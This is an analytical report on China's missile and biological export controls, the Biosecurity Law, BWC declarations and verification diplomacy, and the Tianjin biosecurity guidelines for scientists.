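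The control list has two parts. Part I covers complete missiles, rockets and drones, and goods specially designed for them, all of which fall under the separate rules on arms exports. Only designated arms-trading companies can sell these goods, and Huang (2012) listed 11 such companies in *Bridging the gap*. Part II covers dual-use goods, which also fall under the arms rules if they are exported for a military purpose.

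Vibration testers are dual-use goods that shake equipment to see whether it will survive a launch, and many civilian manufacturers use them too. To sell one abroad for civilian use, the exporter first had to register with the trade ministry (Article 7). It then submitted the contract, the machine's technical specifications and certificates naming the end user and end use (Article 8). The buyer had to guarantee that it would keep to the declared use and not pass the machine on without the Chinese government's consent (Article 6).

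The ministry had 45 working days to decide, alone or with other departments, including those of the Central Military Commission (Article 10). If the sale could significantly affect state security or the public interest, the ministry had to refer it to the State Council and the Central Military Commission, and the deadline no longer applied (Article 11). The ministry could suspend or revoke a licence if the buyer broke its promises or a risk of proliferation emerged (Article 15).

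Exporting without a licence could lead to prosecution for smuggling, illegal business operations or revealing state secrets. In less serious cases the ministry could fine the company one to five times its illegal income and take away its right to trade (Article 18). A company that obtained a licence by fraud faced a fine of at most its illegal income (Article 20), so it could be fined less than a company that exported without applying. The ministry announced its first fines under the regulations in 2004.

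### The catch-all clause

No list can include everything useful for building a missile. Article 16 therefore also required a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter "knows or should know" that the buyer would use them directly in a programme to develop missiles or other delivery systems on the control list that could carry weapons of mass destruction.

Because the rule covered what a company "should know", a company could not escape it just by asking no questions. If a buyer refused to explain why it needed an unusually precise machine, or gave a military address, officials could argue that the seller should have realised what the machine was for.

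Other words made the clause narrower. It covered only goods the buyer would use "directly" in the programme, which might exclude a sale to a university that shared its test results with missile engineers. The programme also had to be for a system on China's list, so the clause probably would not cover help with a missile well below the threshold.

The clause left the first decision to the exporter. Article 17 let officials temporarily control specific unlisted goods themselves, but only with approval from the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which was a slow way to stop an imminent shipment. In its 2003 white paper, the State Council Information Office described a broader system, in which exporters had to apply for permission if there was even a risk of proliferation, and officials could stop an export immediately. The Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls*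 warned that acting on suspicion alone might conflict with a 2004 Chinese administrative law.

Critics also asked what the clause meant for the government's own responsibility. The United States usually sanctioned individual companies instead of China itself. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's Missile Controls* called this practice a fiction and argued that Article 16 had ended it. That goes too far, because although the clause made more exports illegal without a licence, a company could still ship goods without telling anyone. It would, however, be much harder for the government to disown an export that the ministry had licensed.

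### How the Chinese list differs from the MTCR annex

In *Briefing by Director General Liu Jieyi on New Export Controls for Missiles* (2002), Liu, a senior Foreign Ministry official, told the press that China had arranged its list differently from the annex, added some items and omitted a "very limited number". Liu said that China did not have some of the omitted items and that its experts did not know exactly what others were. The State Council Information Office called the scope of the list "generally the same" as that of the annex, and the Arms Control Association called the two "virtually identical".

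The *Regulations on Export Control of Missiles and Missile-related Items and Technologies* (China Daily, 2015) use the same main threshold as the 2000 statement. Part I of their list begins with ballistic missiles, space launch vehicles, sounding rockets, cruise missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The 2000 statement did not cover cruise missiles or drones.

Some of the list's technical limits on equipment that missile engineers need are looser than those in the MTCR annex. In the version published by China Daily, the list covers digitally controlled vibration testers that exert a force of 100 kilonewtons or more, whereas the annex starts at 50. It covers wind tunnels from Mach 1.4, or 1.4 times the speed of sound, while the annex starts at Mach 0.9. A Chinese company could therefore export a 60-kilonewton tester without a licence unless the catch-all clause applied.

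The bigger difference concerns complete missiles. The Chinese regulations require a licence for each export, but they contain neither the MTCR's presumption of denial nor the total ban that China promised in 1994, so the ban remained a political promise. Huang wrote that the licence requirement follows the MTCR's presumption of denial, but requiring a licence does not mean presuming that it will be denied. Liu defended case-by-case licensing by saying that the MTCR itself prohibits nothing. That is almost right, although its guidelines do rule out exporting production facilities for Category I missiles.

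### Taiwan and the ten-year delay

In 1992 the United States decided to sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. China said this broke a 1982 joint communiqué, in which the United States had promised not to increase its arms sales to the island and to reduce them gradually. China walked out of talks with the other four permanent members of the Security Council on conventional arms transfers. It also refused to discuss its dealings with Pakistan in detail unless the United States reversed the sale.

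Medeiros argues that from then on Chinese officials linked restraint on missiles to American restraint on Taiwan. They also thought the MTCR was unfair because it restricted the missiles China sold but not the combat aircraft Western countries sold. Wolfsthal accepted that the United States had a double standard and suggested that it limit aircraft sales to the region in return for firm Chinese missile controls.

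Wolfsthal also thought that China might have sent the M-11 parts to Pakistan in response to the sale of F-16s to Taiwan. The timing fits the transfers that led to the 1993 sanctions, but the United States had already imposed sanctions over missile transfers to Pakistan in June 1991, more than a year before the F-16 decision. The F-16 sale therefore cannot explain all the transfers. Arms sales to Taiwan better explain why China was unwilling to put its promises into law. In the later RAND study of China's export controls, Medeiros wrote that this reluctance was "intimately tied" to those sales.

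China also had less reason to hurry than in the chemical field, where the treaty required legislation and set a deadline for declarations. Liu said officials had enforced the 1992 pledge by "administrative means". When American diplomats asked to see the internal control lists in the mid-1990s, Medeiros reports, their Chinese counterparts confirmed that the lists existed but would not show them. Because the controls were unpublished, China could say it was keeping its promise while its officials remained free to decide what the promise covered.

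When asked why the list had taken almost two years after the 2000 statement, Liu pointed to its technical detail. Drafting may explain part of that delay, but not the eight years before the statement, since China had already issued a detailed list of nuclear dual-use goods in 1998. The timing of publication suggests that relations with Washington mattered more. *China Issues Missile Export Controls* (Gordon 2002) reports that Xinhua released the regulations on 25 August. The American deputy secretary of state was visiting Beijing at about that time, and the two presidents were due to meet in Texas in October. Liu denied any connection and said China had published the rules when they were ready, but he used the same briefing to call for an end to American restrictions on satellite launches.

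### The failed bid for membership

With regulations in place, China sought to join the MTCR. The regime's Polish chair had invited it to take part, and in 2004 China's disarmament ambassador, Hu Xiaodi, replied in a formal letter. According to Huang, the letter said China was ready to "positively consider applying", while the Arms Control Association says China applied in July 2004. The members failed to reach consensus on admitting China at their meeting in Seoul that October. A year later in Madrid, they decided not to take up the question.

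American and British officials told the Arms Control Association that the reason was continued concern over how China was carrying out its pledges. Russia and the United Kingdom were more willing than the United States to acknowledge progress, but all the members wanted China to block more sensitive exports. The association thought the main weakness was that Chinese officials judging licence applications took a narrow view of the military uses of dual-use technology, especially for buyers in countries such as Iran.

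According to Huang, the rejection frustrated both sides, and Chinese officials thought it ironic that the regime had not returned the goodwill they had shown by applying. The rejection also made them less interested in joining the Wassenaar Arrangement, the supplier group for conventional arms. By 2012 the talks on MTCR membership had stalled.

China remains outside the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), though its 2025 white paper says that it keeps in contact with the regime. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2011) credits the MTCR with a "certain positive role" and acknowledges that China borrowed from its guidelines and annex. China can copy later changes to the annex, but it has no vote on them and no duty to the regime to adopt them. In December 2024, a general regulation on dual-use exports replaced the 2002 missile rules.

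## Biological export controls and the Biosecurity Law

China issued its first export regulation for dual-use biological goods in October 2002, less than two months after its missile rules. It apparently did not explicitly ban biological weapons inside the country until the Biosecurity Law of 2020.

### Three duties under the Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC lets each party choose its own domestic measures, but it implies three kinds of rules. A university needs an export licence to send a dangerous bacterium abroad, so that China does not help someone else acquire a weapon. Anyone who grows the bacterium to hurt people should face prosecution. The laboratory that stores it needs rules on locks, records and staff to prevent theft.

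| Duty | Where it comes from | Main Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| Not helping others to get biological weapons | BWC, Article III | Decree 365 (2002); since December 2024, the general dual-use regulation |
| Banning weapons work at home | BWC, Article IV | Criminal Law as amended in 2001; Biosecurity Law, Article 61 |
| Keeping pathogens secure | Implied by BWC Article IV; explicit in Resolution 1540 | Measures on storing veterinary cultures (1980) and medical cultures (1985); laboratory biosafety standards; Biosecurity Law, Chapter V |

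### Decree 365

China's State Council issued the *Regulations on Export Control of Dual-Use Biological Agents* as Decree 365 on 14 October 2002, and they took effect on 1 December. The regulations set out a procedure much like the one for missile parts. They covered gifts, exchanges, exhibitions, aid and services as well as sales (Article 2), so a Chinese veterinary institute needed a licence even to give a listed animal virus to a partner abroad.

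The institute had to register with the trade ministry and submit the same kinds of documents as an exporter of missile parts (Articles 6 and 8). The partner had to guarantee that it would not use the virus for biological weapons, and that it would not use it for any undeclared purpose or pass it on without the Chinese government's consent (Article 7).

The ministry had 45 working days to decide on an application to export an animal virus, alone or with other departments. Chinese diplomats told other BWC parties that the other departments were the ministries of foreign affairs, health and agriculture (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Statement on National Implementation Measures*, 2003). The rules for referring sensitive exports to the State Council and for revoking licences also resembled those for missiles (Articles 11 and 15).

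The decree's catch-all clause was stricter than the one for missiles, which required a licence for suspicious exports of unlisted goods. Article 16 banned exports of unlisted goods outright if the exporter knew or should have known that the recipient would use them directly for biological weapons. But Article 18 punished exports without a licence, and the decree required licences only for listed goods. A company that knowingly sold an unlisted fermenter to a biological weapons laboratory would clearly have broken the decree, but it is unclear which fine it would have faced.

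For listed goods, serious cases could lead to prosecution for the same crimes as under the missile rules. In other cases the ministry could confiscate the exporter's illegal income, fine it 50,000 to 250,000 yuan ($7,400 to $37,000) and take away its right to trade. The missile rules allowed fines of up to five times the illegal income. The fixed range is harsher on someone who mails a culture worth a few hundred yuan but more lenient on a manufacturer selling expensive equipment. A company that got its licence by fraud faced a fine of only 20,000 to 100,000 yuan ($2,900 to $15,000), so here too it could pay less than one that exported without applying for a licence.

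### The control list and the Australia Group

The list attached to the decree covered 79 pathogens, 17 toxins and seven categories of equipment, by the Foreign Ministry's count. Both of its two parts contained human pathogens, plant pathogens, genetic material, equipment and related technology, but only Part II contained toxins and animal diseases. The ministry had just 15 working days to decide on goods in Part I, which suggests that officials thought them less dangerous.

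The annex to the State Council's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Export Control* (2002) exempted vaccines, published knowledge, basic research and approved medicines made from toxins. The list also left out the poisons ricin and saxitoxin, but Decree 190 already controlled both, and they are on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The Foreign Ministry said in 2003 that the list conformed to "international practice", without naming the Australia Group. Its categories are very similar to those of the group, which has lists for human and animal pathogens and toxins, plant pathogens, and equipment.

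China was slower to update its list. The Ministry of Commerce issued a revised version on 27 July 2006, effective 1 September, according to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Commercial Information Circular No. 294/2006* (2006). The Foreign Ministry's account of China's biological controls mentions no other revision until a new list for all dual-use goods took effect in December 2024.

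The Australia Group changed its biological lists several times in those 18 years. In March 2022, it clarified that its controls cover any gene specific to a listed virus, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023) explains. China's 2002 list covered only genetic sequences that were linked to a pathogen's ability to cause disease or that coded for a listed toxin. Under that wording, an exporter could have shipped other genes from a listed virus without a licence, unless the catch-all clause applied.

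The State Council replaced Decree 365 with its general dual-use regulation on 1 December 2024.

### What the Biosecurity Law regulates

The National People's Congress Standing Committee passed the Biosecurity Law on 17 October 2020, and it took effect on 15 April 2021. In English, biosafety usually means preventing accidents with pathogens, and biosecurity means preventing their theft and misuse. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2014) noted that many languages have a single term for both. Chinese uses *shengwu anquan* for both, and the Foreign Ministry calls the statute the Law on Biosafety and Biosecurity in English.

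The law's 88 articles cover epidemics, biotechnology, laboratories, human genetic data, invasive species, drug resistance, bioterrorism and biological weapons. The article numbers below follow China Daily's English translation, *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020).

Under the Biosecurity Law, the "central leading body for national security", a Communist Party commission, sets policy and establishes a national coordination mechanism (Article 10). The mechanism's members are the departments for health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs, and "relevant military organs" (Article 11). The mechanism runs a system for monitoring risks, assesses risks regularly and investigates the source of unexplained outbreaks. The law does not name the Ministry of Commerce, which licenses exports, as a member, but a separate group for carrying out the BWC includes that ministry, the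 police and customs.

The Biosecurity Law classes biotechnology research as high, medium or low risk, according to the harm it could do to health, industry, agriculture and the environment (Article 36). Only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk research. They must assess the risks, prepare an emergency plan, and either get approval or file a record (Article 38). The law leaves ministries to decide which research belongs in each class. Because the classes depend on potential harm rather than purpose, they could cover research with weapons uses even if nobody intends to make a weapon.

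Under the Biosecurity Law, scientists may work with a pathogen only in a laboratory with the right protection level (Article 45). Work on highly dangerous pathogens also needs approval from health or agriculture officials at provincial level or above (Article 46). The police supervise security at high-level laboratories, and the laboratory's director must approve everyone who enters (Article 49). Private individuals may not set up a pathogen laboratory (Article 44).

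Since 2006, health officials have reviewed work at more than 60 laboratories in the two highest protection levels, and they make unannounced checks every year, according to a 2025 note by the China Medicinal Biotech Association on a proposed standard. The same kinds of problem keep recurring despite these inspections, including in the management of dangerous strains and samples, though the note does not indicate how serious the problems were.

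The penalties are uneven. Anyone who does biotechnology research that the state prohibits faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan ($150,000 to $1.5 million), or more if the profits were large, and the people responsible can be banned from the field for life (Article 74). But a laboratory that handles a dangerous pathogen at too low a protection level gets only an order to stop and a warning, unless an outbreak or other serious harm follows (Article 76).

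### The provisions on biological weapons and terrorism

Article 61 of the Biosecurity Law prohibits developing, making, acquiring, storing, possessing or using biological weapons. It also prohibits inciting, financing or helping others to get them. The BWC's list of banned activities does not include use or financing, so the Chinese ban is more explicit on these points.

The law's definition of a biological weapon closely follows Article I of the convention. It covers agents and toxins of types and in quantities that peaceful purposes do not justify, as well as equipment designed to deliver them. China Daily's translation garbles the definition so that, taken literally, it would make almost any microbe a weapon. The definition is clear in the Chinese text, printed in the Standing Committee's gazette, 全国人民代表大会常务委员会公报 (2020).

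The definition of bioterrorism is narrower because it requires a political aim. Poisoning someone over a private grudge would not meet it, although other criminal offences would apply.

Article 62 requires ministries to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that terrorists or weapons makers could use. Article 63 requires ministries and military bodies to monitor who acquires, makes and transfers these items within China and who exports them. The domestic monitoring goes beyond Decree 365, which covered only exports, and brings biological controls closer to the chemical controls, which require permits for domestic producers and users. However, the Foreign Ministry's latest account describes only an export list.

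The chapter's last two articles concern the response to a biological attack and the weapons left in China by past wars.

### Changes since 2024

The Standing Committee amended the Biosecurity Law on 26 April 2024, with immediate effect, according to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The change was probably administrative. In March 2024 the State Council had moved oversight of human genetic resources from the science ministry to the health commission, and the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2024) predicted that the law would need a matching amendment. The amended text still contains the chapter on biological weapons (LexisNexis, *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)*, 2024).

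A revised Frontier Health and Quarantine Law took effect on 1 January 2025. It gives customs officers wider powers to examine travellers for infectious disease (Wang, 2024, *Amendment to improve health, quarantine measures*). The law may help contain an outbreak but has little to do with weapons.

### Is developing a biological weapon a crime?

Article 61 of the Biosecurity Law now explicitly prohibits developing biological weapons but sets no penalty, and Chinese law seems to have no specific criminal offence of developing them. Article 82 provides only that violations amounting to a crime lead to criminal liability, so prosecutors have to find an applicable offence in the Criminal Law.

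The 1540 Committee's matrix, which predates the Biosecurity Law, cites Article 9 of the Criminal Law, the general clause on treaty offences, as the prohibition on developing a biological weapon. It cites Articles 114, 115, 125 and 127 for the penalties. Article 9 adds little here, because the BWC places duties on states and defines no crime for individuals.

The other four articles create broad public-safety offences. Since the 2001 amendment, they have covered the illegal handling of infectious pathogens as well as toxic substances. They would be enough to prosecute someone who grew a dangerous bacterium for an attack. They are less suited to prosecuting a scientist who designed a more harmful virus on a computer, or an engineer who built a device to spray one, because neither would necessarily have handled a pathogen.

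Gao Hucheng, whose committee had drafted the Biosecurity Law, presented the bill in October 2019 and said that the Criminal Law had no provisions on "biological crime". The first draft therefore contained its own criminal penalties. At least one concerned breaches of research ethics, but the published record does not show whether any of them mentioned biological weapons.

The Standing Committee's legal committee removed the criminal penalties in April 2020 so that all crimes would stay in one code, and said it would consider new offences in the next amendment to the Criminal Law. That October, some members asked for criminal penalties again. The committee replied that the code already covered threats to public safety, and that the draft amendment dealt with biosecurity crimes such as illegally collecting human genetic resources.

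No later source identifies a dedicated weapons offence. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, still cites the 2001 amendment when describing criminal law in this field. The Biosecurity Law's administrative fines may fill part of the gap. Article 74 punishes biotechnology research that the state prohibits, and Article 61 prohibits developing biological weapons, so officials could plausibly fine a company for weapons research before it had made anything. However, a fine is a weak penalty for weapons research, and a specific crime would be easier for scientists and judges to understand.

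### Can the law restrain a state programme?

Governments, as well as companies and laboratories, can make biological weapons. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining the BWC, partly through a nominally civilian organisation. The convention prohibits such programmes, but domestic law is poorly suited to stopping a government that has decided to start one.

Article 61's ban on weapons makes no exception for the state, so on its face it applies to the army too. But Article 87 leaves the biosecurity activities of the People's Liberation Army and the armed police to the Central Military Commission, which must make separate rules under the law's "principles". The ban is presumably one of those principles. Even so, the military would supervise itself on the most important question, whether its defensive research uses more of a pathogen than protection requires.

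The Biosecurity Law gives inspection powers to civilian government departments (Articles 25 and 26) and does not expressly let them enter military laboratories. Military bodies also sit on the national coordination mechanism and help monitor dangerous organisms. Article 86 protects biosecurity information that counts as a state secret. If China's leaders approved a weapons programme, they would also control the bodies responsible for detecting it.

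The law could still make some difference, because it gives scientists and mid-level officials a legal reason to refuse to take part in weapons work and makes it harder for a military institute to start such work without its superiors' knowledge. Both effects depend on leaders who want the ban to hold. Every country's domestic ban has this weakness to some extent, but it is greater where courts, legislators and journalists cannot investigate the military independently. Outside inspectors could provide a check, but the BWC has none.

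### A treaty law or a security law?

The Foreign Ministry presents the Biosecurity Law as part of how China carries out the BWC, and says it "fully reflected China's political commitment" to the convention. The law's text gives this some support. Article 61 is the kind of prohibition that Article IV of the BWC requires, and the law's definition of a weapon comes almost directly from the treaty.

The treaty has a smaller role in the drafting record. Gao gave five reasons for the law, the first being national security, and the BWC appeared in the fifth, alongside conventions on biodiversity and plants. He described the relevant part of the bill as defending against "the threat of biological weapons", meaning weapons others might use against China. Only five of the law's 88 articles are in the chapter on weapons and terrorism, and two of those deal with the consequences of attacks and past wars.

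The bill had its first reading in October 2019, before the Covid-19 pandemic, though the law is often described as a response to it. Discussion at that time was limited and mostly about dangers such as the misuse of biotechnology, according to China Policy's *Xi Jinping* (2020). In February 2020 Xi called for lawmakers to pass the bill faster. Qin Tianbao, a law professor at Wuhan University, told CGTN (2021), a state broadcaster, that the epidemic had sped up the law's adoption.

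Covid-19 also changed the law's content. In April 2020 the legal committee added duties to monitor outbreaks, report them promptly and trace their source, citing problems that the epidemic had exposed. It also added tighter laboratory rules and a statement that the Communist Party leads biosecurity work.

Outside analysts found that the Biosecurity Law lacked practical detail. The Pandora Report's *Assessing China's New Biosafety Law* (2021) criticised it for not clearly setting out laboratory safety procedures. The legal committee answered similar complaints by saying that this was a framework law and that more specialised rules would supply the details.

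The law looks like a national security law that the pandemic accelerated and expanded, with a short section that implements the BWC. Article 61 has the same legal effect whatever the legislators' motives, and it gave China an explicit ban on biological weapons 36 years after the country joined the convention. Those motives may explain why they wrote detailed penalties for foreigners who collect Chinese genetic material (Article 80) but none specifically for making a biological weapon.

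## Biological declarations and the Tianjin guidelines

The BWC has no inspectors, so outsiders depend heavily on what China discloses about its biological work. China has sent the other parties a declaration every year since 1989, and it promotes the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists. It also says it wants a verification system added to the convention. The United States says China's declarations leave out a past weapons programme.

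### Returns, verified declarations and codes

Suppose a Chinese army institute studies botulinum toxin to develop an antidote. The convention allows this, but the same work could help someone make a weapon. Outsiders could get some assurance about the institute in several ways:

- *A confidence-building return.* China names the institute and describes its work on a form that other governments can read but nobody checks.
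- *A verified declaration.* China reports the institute to an international body that can send inspectors, as it already does with its chemical plants.
- *A voluntary code.* The institute's scientists undertake to think about how others might misuse their results. They do not have to report anything to a foreign government.

Delegates at talks in August 2025 said the returns were designed to build trust, not to assess compliance, and could not be the model for verified declarations. This account comes from CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), a series of reports by Richard Guthrie, who follows the talks in Geneva.

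### What the forms ask

The parties set up the exchange in 1987, expanded it in 1991 and simplified it in 2011. Returns are due each April and cover the previous year.

| Form | What the state reports |
|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest level of containment, or the next level down if it has none |
| A, part 2 | Any biological defence research programme, with its aims, funding and main facilities |
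| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease |
| C | Its policy on publishing biological research |
| E | Laws and regulations on biological weapons, pathogen trade and biosafety |
| F | Offensive and defensive research programmes since 1 January 1946 |
| G | Plants that make human vaccines |

The parties dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists, in 2011. Most of the other forms cover things that could be signs of a weapons programme. A vaccine plant, for example, has equipment for growing microbes in bulk. An unusual outbreak may come from a laboratory accident, as in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and officials blamed tainted meat.

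China began filing annual declarations five years after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention and has done so every year since. Only a little over 110 members, about three in five, filed in 2024. The U.S. State Department calls the declarations a politically binding commitment, but governments still disagree about whether filing is mandatory.

Each state decides whether to make its return public. China does not appear to publish its own, so most of what outsiders know about them is second-hand. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says they mainly cover outbreaks, top-level laboratories, legislation, defence research, publications and vaccine plants. That list matches every current form except Form F, which covers past programmes. But the list ends with "etc.", so the omission doesn't show that China leaves Form F blank.

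The United States, as a fellow party, can read China's returns, and the State Department says none of them has ever disclosed an offensive programme. China does acknowledge defence research. The *China Biological Overview* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports that China describes the military's Institute of Microbiology and Epidemiology in Beijing as a biodefence facility.

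### The US allegations

The US government has published concerns about China and the BWC since 1993, but its judgments have varied a good deal. The 2005 and 2014 quotations below come from NTI's overview.

| US report | Judgment about China |
|---|---|
| 2005 | It "maintains some elements of an offensive BW capability", in violation of the convention |
| 2010 | Much remained uncertain, because China had disclosed nothing about its earlier activities |
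| 2014 | The information "did not establish" that China was doing anything the convention prohibits |
| 2022 | Offensive work continued until 1987, and current dual-use research raised concerns |
| 2024 | Military research on marine toxins raised concerns |
| 2025 | An offensive programme ran until at least the late 1980s, and recent toxin research raised concerns |

The 2022 finding comes from The Washington Times (2022). The Washington Times (2024) reported that the marine toxins had not appeared in earlier editions.

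In its April 2025 report, the State Department says China's offensive programme began in the 1950s, with production at two facilities, in Beijing and in Lingbao, Henan province. It says China "reportedly weaponized" ricin, botulinum toxins and the bacteria that cause anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia.

The department puts production at the two sites before "China signing the BWC in 1972". The convention opened for signature that year, but the People's Republic did not sign it and only acceded in 1984. Producing weapons before then would not have breached the BWC. If the programme lasted until 1987, however, it overlapped with China's membership by about three years. As a member, China was also required by Article II to destroy any weapons it still had or divert them to peaceful purposes.

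The department says only that it lacks the information to judge whether China has met that duty. China says it never had biological weapons, so it can hardly supply records of destroying them. It did declare former chemical weapons plants, under a treaty that sends inspectors to look at them. The difference could mean that China admits past programmes when a treaty makes concealment risky, or that it had no biological programme to admit.

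The allegations about current research are weaker. The State Department says that Chinese military medical institutions did toxin and biotechnology research "with potential BW applications" in 2024, and that China's returns omit work on marine toxins. The returns would be incomplete if that work belonged to a defence programme, which Form A covers. The forms would not necessarily require China to report a civilian institute's research on a shellfish poison as a possible painkiller.

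The Washington Times wrote in April 2025 that the Chinese military was using artificial intelligence in this research. The department's report had said only that China was "probably" capable of using publicly available AI tools for such work.

The department also uses milder wording for China than for some other countries. It says Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and are violating the convention, but it does not say this of China today.

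The public version of the report cites no documents, witnesses or satellite images to support its claims about China, though it notes that more information may exist in classified form. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists, makes a similar complaint about an earlier edition as a whole. Without the evidence, readers cannot tell whether the shift from "violation" in 2005 to "did not establish" in 2014, and back towards suspicion, reflects new intelligence, stricter standards of proof or the state of relations with Beijing.

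China has repeatedly denied ever developing biological weapons, and at a BWC conference in 1991 its delegation described a policy of "not developing, producing or stockpiling" them. It also points to its history as a victim of these weapons. Japanese forces used them in China between 1937 and 1945, and according to NTI more than 250,000 Chinese citizens may have died. That history makes China's hostility to biological weapons credible, but it could equally have given its leaders in the 1950s a reason to want a deterrent.

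China has done little to answer the specific American questions. Its officials missed a video meeting on the subject in 2020, citing technical problems, according to The Washington Times (2021). It was the first time in four years that China had not met US officials about these concerns. The newspaper's 2022 article reported that China had refused to meet for the second year in a row. Avoiding a meeting is poor evidence of a weapons programme, but the convention offers few other ways to resolve suspicions.

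### What an unverified return can settle

An admission in a return is much stronger evidence than a denial, because governments have little reason to confess falsely. If China wrote on Form F that it had once made anthrax weapons at Lingbao, the main historical dispute would be over. Other states learn only China's official position from a statement that it had no such programme.

Regular filing also does little to prove compliance. Russia files returns too, and the State Department says they have consistently reported "nothing new to declare" on defence research, yet the department believes Russia has an active biological weapons programme.

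Analysts can still use the returns by comparing the declared defence laboratories with scientific papers, procurement notices and satellite images. If an army laboratory publishes work on plague but is missing from the return, another government can ask why. To keep filing false returns, officials would also have to lie in writing every year, and a later government or a defector could expose the lie.

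But a declaration cannot show that there are no undeclared sites, and it gives only the state's own account of why a laboratory does its research. Inspectors would also struggle to establish the research's purpose. They can check a chemical plant partly by comparing what goes in with what comes out, but microbes reproduce and die, so inspectors would learn much less from the quantity a laboratory holds.

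### China's position on verification

China has long asked for verification of the BWC. When it joined, it named the lack of effective verification measures as one of the convention's defects. A group of government experts known as VEREX identified 21 possible measures in 1993, and from 1995 to 2001 the parties negotiated a legally binding protocol. The draft would have required states to declare relevant facilities, accept routine visits to them and admit investigators at short notice.

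In its 2000 defence white paper, China called a verification mechanism "necessary". But when the chair of the talks produced a compromise text in 2001, China joined Iran, Cuba and Pakistan in objecting that the text promoted a discriminatory system of export controls. That July the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. The talks collapsed, which China says it regrets.

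China has since called for new negotiations. In September 2021 its ambassador said he hoped the next review conference would restart the protocol talks, according to CGTN. The conference, held in late 2022, instead created a working group to look for ways to strengthen the convention, "including possible legally-binding measures". China submitted a paper on verification to the group in December 2023. Shen Jian, a Chinese disarmament ambassador, told a UN committee in October 2025 that a verification mechanism was "the most effective means" of ensuring compliance (Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*).

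By February 2026 the members agreed that the 2027 review conference should set up a further group on compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States wanted the group to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction, while others wanted it to cover the whole convention, including Article X, on sharing biotechnology for peaceful uses.

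Members of the BWC Working Group had settled most of the verification text by the end of the August session. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) lists Iran and Russia, but not China, as the delegations that had objected in recent sessions. Members had by then provisionally accepted 93.5% of the draft report, but the group works by consensus, so any member can still block the whole report. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes controls on the transfer of biological goods as still deeply contested. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Even if it succeeds, it will lead to more talks about verification, and inspections will still be a long way off.

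Defenders of China's position can point out that it has asked for much the same thing for four decades. China did object to the 2001 text, but it was the United States that abandoned a protocol, and in August 2026 American delegates were still questioning the words "legally-binding". China has also accepted hundreds of OPCW inspections, which shows that it can tolerate foreign inspectors in a large civilian industry. A government determined to hide a weapons programme would be taking a risk by repeatedly inviting inspection.

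Sceptics would answer that China risks little by supporting verification. Any protocol needs the agreement of nearly 190 states, so China can support verification in principle without expecting inspectors soon. When it had an actual text to consider, it objected over access to technology. In 2016 China and Pakistan proposed a regime that again combined export controls with international cooperation. China could also publish its returns, answer the American questions about Lingbao, or invite foreign experts to review its laboratories now, without waiting for a treaty.

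The sceptics have the better argument about what China's statements prove. The statements are good evidence that China would take part in negotiations, but Shen did not specify which sites inspectors could enter or how much notice they would have to give. A military medical institute would be the hardest case. China's experience with the OPCW is only partly reassuring, since the great majority of OPCW inspections in China take place at civilian plants or concern Japanese weapons.

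### The Tianjin guidelines

At the 2016 BWC review conference, China proposed a code of conduct for biologists. Two years later it held a seminar in Tianjin on a draft, together with the convention's support office. Tianjin University then worked on the text with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies. Scientists from about 20 countries took part and agreed on the *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* in July 2021.

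The document is a template that universities and professional bodies can adapt for their own codes. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists its ten principles, which ask for roughly the following:

1. *Ethical standards:* use biology for peaceful purposes and human benefit.
2. *Laws and norms:* know and obey the rules, including the ban on biological weapons.
3. *Responsible conduct of research:* act with integrity and guard against misuse.
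4. *Respect for research participants:* protect the people and animals in studies.
5. *Research process management:* assess the risks of a project and manage them as it proceeds.
6. *Education and training:* teach staff and students about these risks.
7. *Research finding dissemination:* weigh the benefits of publishing against the harm it could do.
8. *Public engagement on science and technology:* explain the benefits and risks honestly.
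9. *Role of institutions:* stop others from misusing the institution's equipment and expertise.
10. *International cooperation:* work with foreign colleagues on preventing misuse.

These principles address dangers that state declarations largely do not cover, such as a well-meaning researcher publishing a method for making a virus spread more easily. They include no penalties, and a scientist whose government has ordered secret weapons work could not rely on them for protection.

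The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the guidelines. The endorsement gives them scientific standing outside China but does not oblige any academy's members to follow them. China circulated the guidelines at the UN General Assembly, and its Foreign Ministry says the World Health Organization incorporated them into its 2022 guidance on responsible life-science research.

Governments have been less welcoming of the guidelines. At the August 2026 session, the United States proposed deleting the sentence about them from the working group's draft report, although an American university had helped to write the guidelines. Iran suggested that the group merely "take note" of them. China replied that an earlier draft had used "endorse" and that China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

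There is little evidence that laboratories use the guidelines. The Foreign Ministry's 2025 and 2026 accounts describe the endorsements in detail but do not name any university or institute, in China or elsewhere, that has written the principles into its own rules. In October 2025, four years after the guidelines were completed, Shen was still encouraging scientists and institutions to "voluntarily draw on" them.

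## Nuclear-test monitoring stations on Chinese territory

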